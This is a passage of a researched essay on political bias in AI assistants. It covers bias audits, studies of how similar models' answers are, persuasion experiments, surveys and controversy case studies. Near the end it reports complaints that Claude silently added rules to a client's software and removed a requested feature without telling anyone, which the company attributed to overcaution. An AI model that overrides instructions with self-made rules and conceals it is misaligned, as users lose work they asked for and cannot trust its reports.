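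OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. But very few conversations are about politics. If the political share is about half a percent, as it was in Anthropic's data on US conversations with Claude, up to 2 percent of political answers could be biased. That rate would still be low, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Post's 80 percent unless most political questions are much milder than the Post's or OpenAI's grader is more lenient than the newspaper was.

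Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for help from opposite sides, such as making the case for the Democrats' health policy and for the Republicans'. A model scores well on even-handedness if both responses are equally helpful and thorough. In most of these prompts, the user supplies a viewpoint, so the score is weak evidence of default behavior. A model could volunteer only left-wing arguments on voter ID and still get full marks if it wrote equally good liberal and conservative essays on request.

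The table sets these scores beside two of the other audits. The last column covers only conversations in which the user had revealed nothing.

| Company | Even-handedness, 2025 (Anthropic) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 (The Decoder) | Abortion answers taking no position, July 2026 (Timoneda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 2% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 100% |
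| xAI | 96% | 40% | 98% |
| Google | 97% | 7% | 100% (Gemma) |

OpenAI ranks as the most one-sided every time, and Google as the least or joint least. xAI and Google score almost the same in Anthropic's test but far apart in the Post's. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

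Outsiders can't fully check these evaluations. Brookings complains that OpenAI gives no way to reproduce its work and little detail on how it developed the prompts. Nobody outside the company can examine the sample of real conversations either. This complaint applies less to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so anyone can rerun its evaluation.

Hall's objection applies to both companies. He argues the public won't trust grades companies give themselves, and his research found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt such grades. When models sorted news articles by politics, they often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19 percent of far-left content and only 2 percent of far-right content.

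Anthropic tried to answer this objection by using other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 percent of individual judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85 percent of the time. The largest gap was over Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them, while polite and neutral, never did what the user had asked. High agreement is reassuring if the graders' mistakes are independent, but if all the leading models make the same mistakes, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

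### Similarity beyond politics

Models from different companies seem to have a good deal in common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and answers to each that reflected different values. Someone grieving, for example, might prefer a reply that draws on religious faith or a purely secular one. People chose the answers they liked best, and the models answered the same prompts freely.

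People's choices varied widely in every country, but almost all of the models' English answers were secular and focused on self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because people chose from options designed to include both extremes. Even so, it shows that switching to another company's assistant wouldn't have helped most people who wanted a more traditional answer.

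Training can also preserve this uniformity, because raters can reward only the answers they are shown. If all of those answers are secular, a religious rater can't express a preference for anything else. When the models gave sets of four ordinary answers, only 15 percent of the sets included at least one traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a fix. The answers are produced together, so that including one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. When they told a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. Models also learned minority preferences better from one model's answers produced this way than from the ordinary answers of 21 different models. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset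 of 233,319 choices between answers, which any developer can train on.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a better-known study, makes a stronger claim about uniformity. The researchers gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

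Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will be similar anyway because they share a topic and a format. Even answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remains, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did. It is unknown how much of that excess is specific to AI, because nobody collected human answers to the same requests.

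They also dispute the original study's most famous example, in which 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly produced "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". In the part of the original data they could check, 90 percent of the answers used the river and only 3 percent used weaving, which wasn't the second most common image. This corrects the example but doesn't show that the models are original. Their more useful finding is that a prompt can reliably make answers more varied, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result and suggests that the uniformity is largely in the models' defaults.

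### Similar compared with what?

Comparing assistants can't expose a factual error they all share, and several studies have found that models' errors coincide more often than chance would predict. Jo, Garg and Raghavan's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that this finding depends heavily on how chance is defined.

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent, so their results match on 68 percent. Now suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60 percent of the hard half right, still with independent mistakes. Their results match on all the easy questions and 52 percent of the hard ones, or 76 percent overall. The extra eight points come entirely from some questions being harder than others.

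Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 exam questions. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide similarity, because if every model in a study misses a question due to a shared flaw, the question will just look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their training, the models looked independent. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models.

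Political audits have an equivalent problem, although value judgments have no right answers and so can't be difficult in this sense. If nearly everybody answers an audit's questions the same way, any group of models will look alike. Researchers can address this by comparing models with people, as long as they specify which people.

On Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire, leading models from 19 families scored 92.3 percent for agreement with each other, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians within a single party. The score gives credit for near matches, so two people who always differed by one step, between "yes" and "rather yes", would still score about 94 percent on the study's main scoring formula. Whether a model was American or Chinese made no measurable difference to its position. On the referendums, however, GPT-5.4 matched the winning side 98 percent of the time and Grok only 60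 percent, so these companies' models look very similar on one test and quite different on the other.

### Do more vendors mean more variety?

On contested American questions, rival assistants differ more in how often they take a side than in which side they take. All six models in the Post's test, including the two whose makers advertise them as an alternative, gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. The exceptions are narrow, such as Grok's answers on transgender rights and its treatment of conservatives who ask about abortion. So far, more vendors have brought little of the external pluralism that American cities had in 1924, when a Republican paper might compete with a Democratic one.

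A rough calculation suggests that the leading assistant's default behavior matters more than how many rivals it has. The calculation uses the Post's figures for the five models whose companies also appear in October's US web traffic data, and assumes that everyone asks the same political questions. With the actual market shares, about 61 percent of answers would contain only left-leaning arguments. With equal shares, 48 percent would. If Gemini had a monopoly, 7 percent would. The figures come from June's models under a 30-word limit, so the percentages themselves mean little, but their order is informative.

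An assistant that presents both sides gives its reader variety, and probably more of it than several one-sided assistants would, because few people consult a second one. Measures of behavioral similarity would not capture this. Ten assistants that all gave the same two-sided answer on voter ID would look less diverse than ten that each defended a different position, even if each user saw only one of those positions.

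But one company presenting both sides isn't a full substitute for independent companies, because it still chooses what goes into each side's case. It can also change the default in the next release without users having any way to notice. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because the earlier conversations had been saved, and nobody can now ask Grok 3 new questions.

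## Experiments and surveys: how much a default moves opinion, and what people want

The left lean in many assistants' answers makes their defaults more politically important only if it changes what people believe. In most of the many experiments on AI and political opinion, researchers tell the model to persuade people, but ChatGPT has no such instructions when someone asks it about voter ID laws. Only a smaller group of experiments comes close to testing default behavior, using either models that lean politically but aren't told to persuade, or ordinary assistants with no political instructions.

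### Models told to persuade

Two large persuasion studies appeared in late 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the Science study, covered nearly 77,000 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to that position on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

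The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and more of its claims were inaccurate. A routine update can therefore change how much a model's political lean moves users' opinions, even if the lean stays the same.

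It's less clear how much conversation adds to the effect of a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or customized messages over a generic one. Even in the Hackenburg study, the written message moved opinion by about 7 points. People who only read AI summaries in search results may therefore be influenced too, although those summaries aren't written as advocacy.

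The Nature study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, took place before real elections. In the US part, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and that the pro-Trump model had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. Shifts in Canada and Poland reached about ten points. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, according to David Rand, a senior author of both papers, roughly one in ten participants in those two countries changed the vote they said they would cast.

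Rand told Scientific American that the US effect was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the models were more persuasive in written exchanges.

But participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and they had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues say it's unclear whether people would keep up a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot outside a survey. These experiments are a good guide to what a campaign could do with a chatbot, but for an assistant's default behavior they mostly suggest an upper limit on how much it could move opinion.

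### Models that only lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants didn't know their version might be slanted. In one task they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After discussing it with the conservative version, Democrats moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who had the liberal version moved about 8 percent the other way.

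The versions used much the same persuasion techniques but emphasized different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. Just over half of the people who had a slanted version noticed the slant, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't notice. This suggests that a warning label may not solve the problem, though the sample was small and the comparison wasn't randomized.

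This lean was also much stronger than a typical default. The liberal version never declined to take a stance on the Political Compass Test, while the neutral one declined 76 percent of the time. Fisher, Feng and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterward. The other task used obscure subjects that few people have firm views on, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to leave).

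Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, included a version with no assigned stance. They had 616 British adults either talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes or simply record their own views. The question was whether feminism has gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Compared with people who only recorded their views:

| GPT-4o's instructions | Shift on the 11-point scale |
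|---|---|
| No stance | 0.37 toward "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 toward "too far" |

None of the versions was told to persuade. The version with no stance shifted people's opinions about as much as the one that had to argue that feminism had gone too far, but in the opposite direction.

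GPT-4o also argued poorly for the "too far" position. When users disagreed with that version, it engaged with their reasons only about a quarter of the time, compared with 83 percent for the version on the other side. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in lean weakened its arguments. If so, a conservative who tells an assistant to argue from the right may get weaker arguments than a liberal who asks for the reverse, and customization won't fully remove the effect of the default. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may simply be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. They also tested only one topic, on a model that OpenAI has since retired. But the Nature results point the same way. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions.

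*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary assistants. The study assigned each of 4,088 Americans to GPT-5, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama or DeepSeek. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, climate and voting rules, while the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On the US political questions, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That average may overstate the conversation's effect, because it counts moves in both directions and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican barely changed.

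Not all of this movement is a reason for alarm. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses the issues. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. A person who changes their mind about a carbon target because an assistant gave them a fact they lacked hasn't obviously been wronged, although the side that lost a supporter may still object.

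The stakes depend more on how assistants differ from each other than on how much they move opinion overall. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant difference in how the six assistants moved people's opinions, so someone who leaves ChatGPT for Grok may end up with much the same views. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a difference of a few points on a 100-point scale could easily have gone undetected. The proposals also left out immigration, where we might expect larger differences.

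Less is known about the effects of assistants that lean politically while helping people write. Fisher, Feng and colleagues describe results from autocomplete experiments as mixed. Frantzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing. This deserves more study, since far more people ask an assistant to fix an email than to discuss a political issue at length.

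### From a conversation to an electorate

Suppose the default of a popular assistant favors one candidate. Its effect on the whole electorate is roughly

share of voters exposed × shift among them × fraction that lasts × fraction left after offsetting exposure

For the share exposed, take the 13 percent of US adults who told Pew they get news from chatbots. For the shift, take 4 points on a 100-point scale, which is about what Frantzi and colleagues found for the version with no stance. Let 40 percent of it last until election day, in line with Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Finally, assume that friends, television and other assistants cancel a quarter of what remains. (That last number is a guess.) The result is

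0.13 × 4 × 0.4 × 0.75 ≈ 0.16

If the scale measures each person's chance of voting for the candidate, this is 0.16 percent of the vote, or about one voter in 640. In a two-candidate race the opponent loses what the candidate gains, so the margin changes by about 0.3 points, enough to decide only a very close election. This estimate compares a leaning assistant with a neutral one. If the other side would instead make the assistant lean equally toward its own candidate, the difference in the margin is twice as large.

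The answer changes enormously with the inputs:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters exposed | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| Shift among them, in points | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fraction that lasts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Fraction left after offsetting exposure | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shift in the electorate, in points | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2 |

In the high case, everyone who uses a chatbot is counted and repeated conversations keep the effect from fading. The effect would then be large enough to swing most of the recent presidential elections. In the low case, it would be too small to notice.

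For a presidential race, the middle figure is probably too high. In the Nature study, a model that openly campaigned for Harris moved Trump supporters by just under 4 points, so a model that merely leans should do less. Voters already know a lot about presidential candidates. Some of the political conversations also come too late to affect votes. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the political share of AI conversations jumped when the result of a US presidential election was announced.

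The calculation also assumes that an assistant pushes everyone the same way. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found, much as Törnberg and Schimmel did, that models shift toward the ideology a user states. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants who could choose their own fact-checking chatbot tended to pick one close to their politics. Pushes in opposite directions would cancel out in the vote count but leave the electorate further apart. Online comments show some sign of this. According to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), liberal authors became more liberal after ChatGPT's release and conservative authors became more conservative.

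Other factors make the figure too low. The experiments measured the effect of one conversation, but a regular user gets the same default for years. The 13 percent leaves out people who read AI search summaries without thinking of them as chatbot news. The shift may also be larger in contests voters know little about, such as a local ballot measure, where the assistant may be their only source.

Evidence from television also suggests that years of exposure can do more than a single conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. If a slanted assistant persuaded the same share of the 13 percent who get news from chatbots, it would move 0.4 to 1 percent of the vote. But Gentzkow and colleagues found that partisan newspapers had no effect on vote shares, and few people use a chatbot the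 way a loyal viewer watches Fox.

The default of a dominant assistant could probably move a national vote by a fraction of a point. That is enough to interest campaigns, but too little to support the idea that whoever writes ChatGPT's specification decides who becomes president. Politicians may still fight over the specification as if it decided elections, because "one in ten switched" is easier to remember than 0.16.

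### What people ask for

If most people want the same thing from an assistant, a company could give it to them and remove much of the reason to fight. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed short written answers from 1,500 people asked to imagine telling an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent. Helpfulness and friendliness came next at 23 percent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each.

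Agreement on truthfulness is less helpful than it sounds, because people meant different things by it:

- Most simply asked for facts or accuracy, often with a request to avoid bias.
- Some wanted all sides of a question, so that they could decide for themselves.
- Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or told the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

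On voter ID, someone in the third group might want an assistant to lead with what election researchers have found, while someone in the last group might distrust those researchers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at a sample of these people's conversations with models. One user, who may well have wanted the truth, asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

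The most common objection, raised by 18 percent, was to AI that tries to influence people or is biased. Respondents again agreed on the principle but saw different biases, with some complaining of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others of a "white male eurocentric" one. They disagreed more openly about restrictions on what an AI will say. Of the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions, about two thirds wanted them and nearly a quarter opposed them, with some calling them censorship.

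These percentages are rough, because respondents wrote whatever came to mind in about 40 words, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Respondents who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want to be lied to.

People may also reward something different from what they ask for. In their paper on political neutrality, Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views, and add that some users may see attempts at neutrality as censorship. A company that trains on users' choices could therefore build a more flattering assistant than the one its users described. The high ratings for balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' survey are more encouraging.

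### Party or person?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents differed by gender, education and region. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely to ask for friendliness. But the analysis had no variable for party, and the respondents came from 75 countries, so it can't show whether Democrats and Republicans want different things. Respondents also disagreed a lot about things with no obvious connection to party, such as whether an AI should sound human. User settings can handle that kind of disagreement fairly well, because one person's choice of chatbot style doesn't affect who wins elections.

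Party matters more when people are asked who should be in charge. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The figures show the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
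|---|---|---|
| Not confident in the government | 74% | 61% |
| Not confident in companies | 65% | 53% |

In 2024 the figures for government were 54 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, so the parties have switched positions. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president probably explains more of this than any new thinking about regulation. Each party's view of the Fairness Doctrine similarly depended on whom it seemed to help. The gap over companies is also new, as the parties barely differed on that question two years earlier.

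Still, majorities in both parties distrust both the government and companies. If the government imposed a default, most of the opposing party and many of the governing party's own voters would be against it from the start. Leaving the choice to companies doesn't avoid this distrust.

The partisan conflict seems to be more about particular answers than about what assistants should be like. People across the political spectrum can ask for honesty and no bias, then divide along political lines when they see a one-sided answer about abortion or policing, as Stray and colleagues' participants did.

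None of this evidence measures how much people care about other people's assistants. Respondents who imagined instructing an AI may have meant their own assistant or everyone's, and someone who wants an assistant free of "political correctness" might be happy for a neighbor to keep a more cautious one. To find out, a pollster would have to ask Democrats and Republicans whether they would let the other side have a different default.

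## Case reports: controversies over chatbot answers

Most of the people who complained about Gemini's pictures in 2024 or Grok's posts in 2025 were objecting to what the assistant had produced for somebody else. Such controversies are rough evidence that people care how other people's assistants behave, which the surveys didn't measure. They also show what companies change under pressure and when governments get involved.

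### Gemini's images and its answer about Modi

In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures got some that were plainly wrong, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Brookings also mentions images of the Founding Fathers and of US senators from the 1800s, and considers this the incident that first drew public attention to political bias in generative AI. Conservatives took it as proof of Big Tech's "woke" agenda.

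Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google was trying to correct for stereotypes in its training data, as OpenAI had done with its image generator in 2022, but it overcorrected.

Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable". Google restored the feature for some paying users that August, but its critics kept using the episode long afterward. The July 2025 federal order on "woke AI" used images like these as an example.

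In the same week, a user in India asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were much more guarded, and a post comparing the answers spread quickly. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics.

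On March 1, weeks before a general election, Chandrasekhar's ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering AI models that were still unreliable. Startup founders protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. For those two weeks, India had something like the contest model's single rule for every provider. The dispute had grown from one assistant's answer to the whole industry in about a week, so a more fragmented market wouldn't have kept it small.

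Google also began limiting what Gemini would say about the Indian election that March. It had announced plans for such limits the previous December, so the Modi answer may not have been the reason. Still, Gemini did less after both episodes than before, just as radio stations under the Fairness Doctrine could avoid complaints by avoiding controversy. The two episodes may help explain why Gemini later refused political quizzes so consistently, but nobody has shown this.

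The images were a malfunction, and hardly anyone defended them. The answer about Modi was a hedged sentence of a kind that appears in newspapers, but it looked biased next to Gemini's answers about other leaders. A minister mentioned the criminal code in response to that answer, not the images.

### Grok and its owner

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Many had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's earnings. Grok replies publicly under posts that mention it, so anyone could see how little its answers had to do with the questions.

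The genocide claim is false, but Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted versions of it. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but didn't name the person who made the change. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Three months earlier, users had found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had blamed that on an employee too.

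A worse episode followed on July 8, a few days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Because xAI was by then publishing the prompts, outsiders could read a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them. xAI removed the line the same day and deleted many of the posts. A few days later it apologized and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. xAI said the change had left Grok open to influence from other people's posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the instructions involved had told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct.

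The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned Grok's posts about Hitler. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. Six days after the Hitler posts, the U.S. Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its rivals.

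A much milder exchange that month shows more about who sets Grok's defaults. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to Brookings, Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. A day later, a new version of Grok answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to keep the population from shrinking.

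The shift extended beyond a single answer. Brookings cites a New York Times analysis that compared answers from the May and July versions of Grok to a set of political questions. The July answers were further right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government and the economy.

Unlike the provider in the contest model, Musk has his own preferences and can tell his staff to change Grok's defaults to match them. An outside group would first have to persuade him, and might fail however hard it tried. A fight over Grok's defaults is therefore likely to become a fight over Musk, or an attempt to get a government to overrule him.

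His control is also clumsy. The instructions that made Grok less likely to avoid offensive statements probably helped produce the Hitler posts, which he surely didn't want. After all these changes, Grok still scored left of center on one of the two Brookings quizzes.

### ChatGPT's sources on House races

On October 30, 2026, four days before the midterm elections, NPR reported that ChatGPT had been citing websites that looked like local newspapers but promoted Democratic candidates for the House. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarizes the test, in which ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network of sites in 19 of its responses about competitive House races, or about half.

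NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each devoted to one Democrat in a close race. Each of the ten candidates also has a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The security firm VisionHeight traced the ten news sites to a group of 37 sites that promote candidates for federal, state and local office. Most of those candidates are Democrats, though some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. Several groups it contacted denied involvement or didn't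 respond.

Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI wanted to help McCann. ChatGPT searched the web for information about an obscure race, and probably little else online matched a question about affordability so closely. The lean came from the sources, not from training, a specification or a system prompt. Even an assistant with a perfectly balanced default could pass it on, because an honest summary of what is online will favor a side that has published a detailed plan and 16 stories about it.

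Other assistants have the same weakness. In September, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for unreliable sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figure is close to NPR's.

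This is the weak point from the contest model, a source of text that many assistants share. A user who left ChatGPT over the Kalamazoo Beacon could easily get the Beacon, or something like it, from the next assistant.

Three days after the NPR report, the conservative site Legal Insurrection covered the finding in Smith (2026), *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*. The headline blames ChatGPT, which is understandable because readers know ChatGPT and nobody knows who runs the sites. But it also leads readers to suspect OpenAI's politics, which are unlikely to be the cause.

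### Vance's speech and the home security system

Vice President JD Vance complained about political bias in AI assistants in a speech at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama, on December 1, 2026. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, described his remarks as a warning about free speech. The Republicans had just lost the midterms heavily, and Vance also talked about health care and inequality.

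webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), which carries a news agency's account, quotes the passage on AI at length. Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. Without accountability to the American people, he said, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and every response. (He used "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

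Most audits find that the leading assistants lean left, which partly supports Vance's claim. But they don't show that developers embedded their own worldview on purpose, and at least two companies have written instructions to aim for balance. Vance's exception for Musk is the weakest part of his claim, because several audits have found that Grok leans left too, and Musk is the only owner known to have publicly promised to change a political answer and then done it overnight.

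Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) made that last point in The New Republic four days after the speech. She wrote that Vance was warning about people who push their politics into every answer while exempting "the one guy who's been caught doing it". This is a fair criticism of Vance's consistency, but it doesn't answer his complaint about the other assistants, which could lean left regardless of what Musk did.

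Vance's supporters wanted the existing assistants to change. Larry Ward, who runs the tech firm Market Rithm, told Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026) that AI "came to life during peak woke" and would stay woke until someone rooted it out. He wanted the companies to draw on a wider variety of sources and viewpoints. Many progressives could accept this principle of internal pluralism. Companies that applied it would also have to deal with sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which add to the number of sources without adding much independent reporting.

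Vance wanted Congress to pass free-speech protections for the AI era, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of news coverage. He said that without them, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship problem in American history. His party held the presidency at the time, but he was already thinking about what the other side would do with the same power. Fear of losing control later can make a side fight harder now, but it can also make a rule that binds both sides more attractive.

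In the passage's one concrete example, Vance said Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that the system couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. News reports of the speech don't give a source for this, and Semblen notes that outlets repeated it "without further detail". It can't be checked without the homeowner's name, the code or the instructions Claude received, so it remains Vance's unverified claim.

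It does resemble a complaint that circulated in the days before the speech. Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper, wrote on X that Claude had "silently added rules" to his company's software that made it ignore users' skin-tone preferences. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model meant to estimate people's IQ. The conservative site RedState covered the complaint on November 27 in Becker (2026), *'Sabotage': Matchmaker Runs People's Love Interests Through Claude AI*. Vance may have meant a different incident from the same wave of complaints, or heard a garbled version of this one.

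Pearl's Gizmodo article *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026) describes Kozloski's evidence. If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude agreed to add what Keeper asked for, then removed it under a rule it had made up for itself, and didn't tell anyone. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He added that users could ask Claude to review and remove those rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

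That could also explain the security system, if the story is true. A model writing camera software might leave out a feature that guesses an intruder's race because the guess seems risky. But users had some reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's explanation. In June, the documentation for its model Claude Fable 5 had described safeguards that would make the model less effective at certain tasks without telling the user. The safeguards affected people building their own AI models and had nothing to do with race or politics. After an angry reaction, Anthropic said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologized.

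The Keeper complaint also differs in kind from the others. Kozloski's company had told Claude what to do, and he objected that the instruction didn't work, rather than objecting to Claude's default behavior. Letting users choose settings can only calm the fight over defaults if assistants follow those settings, or at least say when they won't.

### What sets off a controversy

If anger depended mainly on market share, ChatGPT should have caused most of it. The table lists each episode with the assistant's share of US visits to seven leading assistants' websites in October 2026. The Gemini and Grok episodes happened before then, but ChatGPT was already far ahead of both.

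| Episode | Share of US web visits | Cause, as far as known | Obvious from a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | 16.5% | Tuning to show a range of people | Yes |
| Gemini on Modi, February 2024 | 16.5% | Unknown | Only beside its other answers |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | 2.6% | Edited system prompt | Yes |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 2.6% | New instructions and a code change | Yes |
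| ChatGPT's sources, October 2026 | 62.9% | Partisan sites in web search | No |
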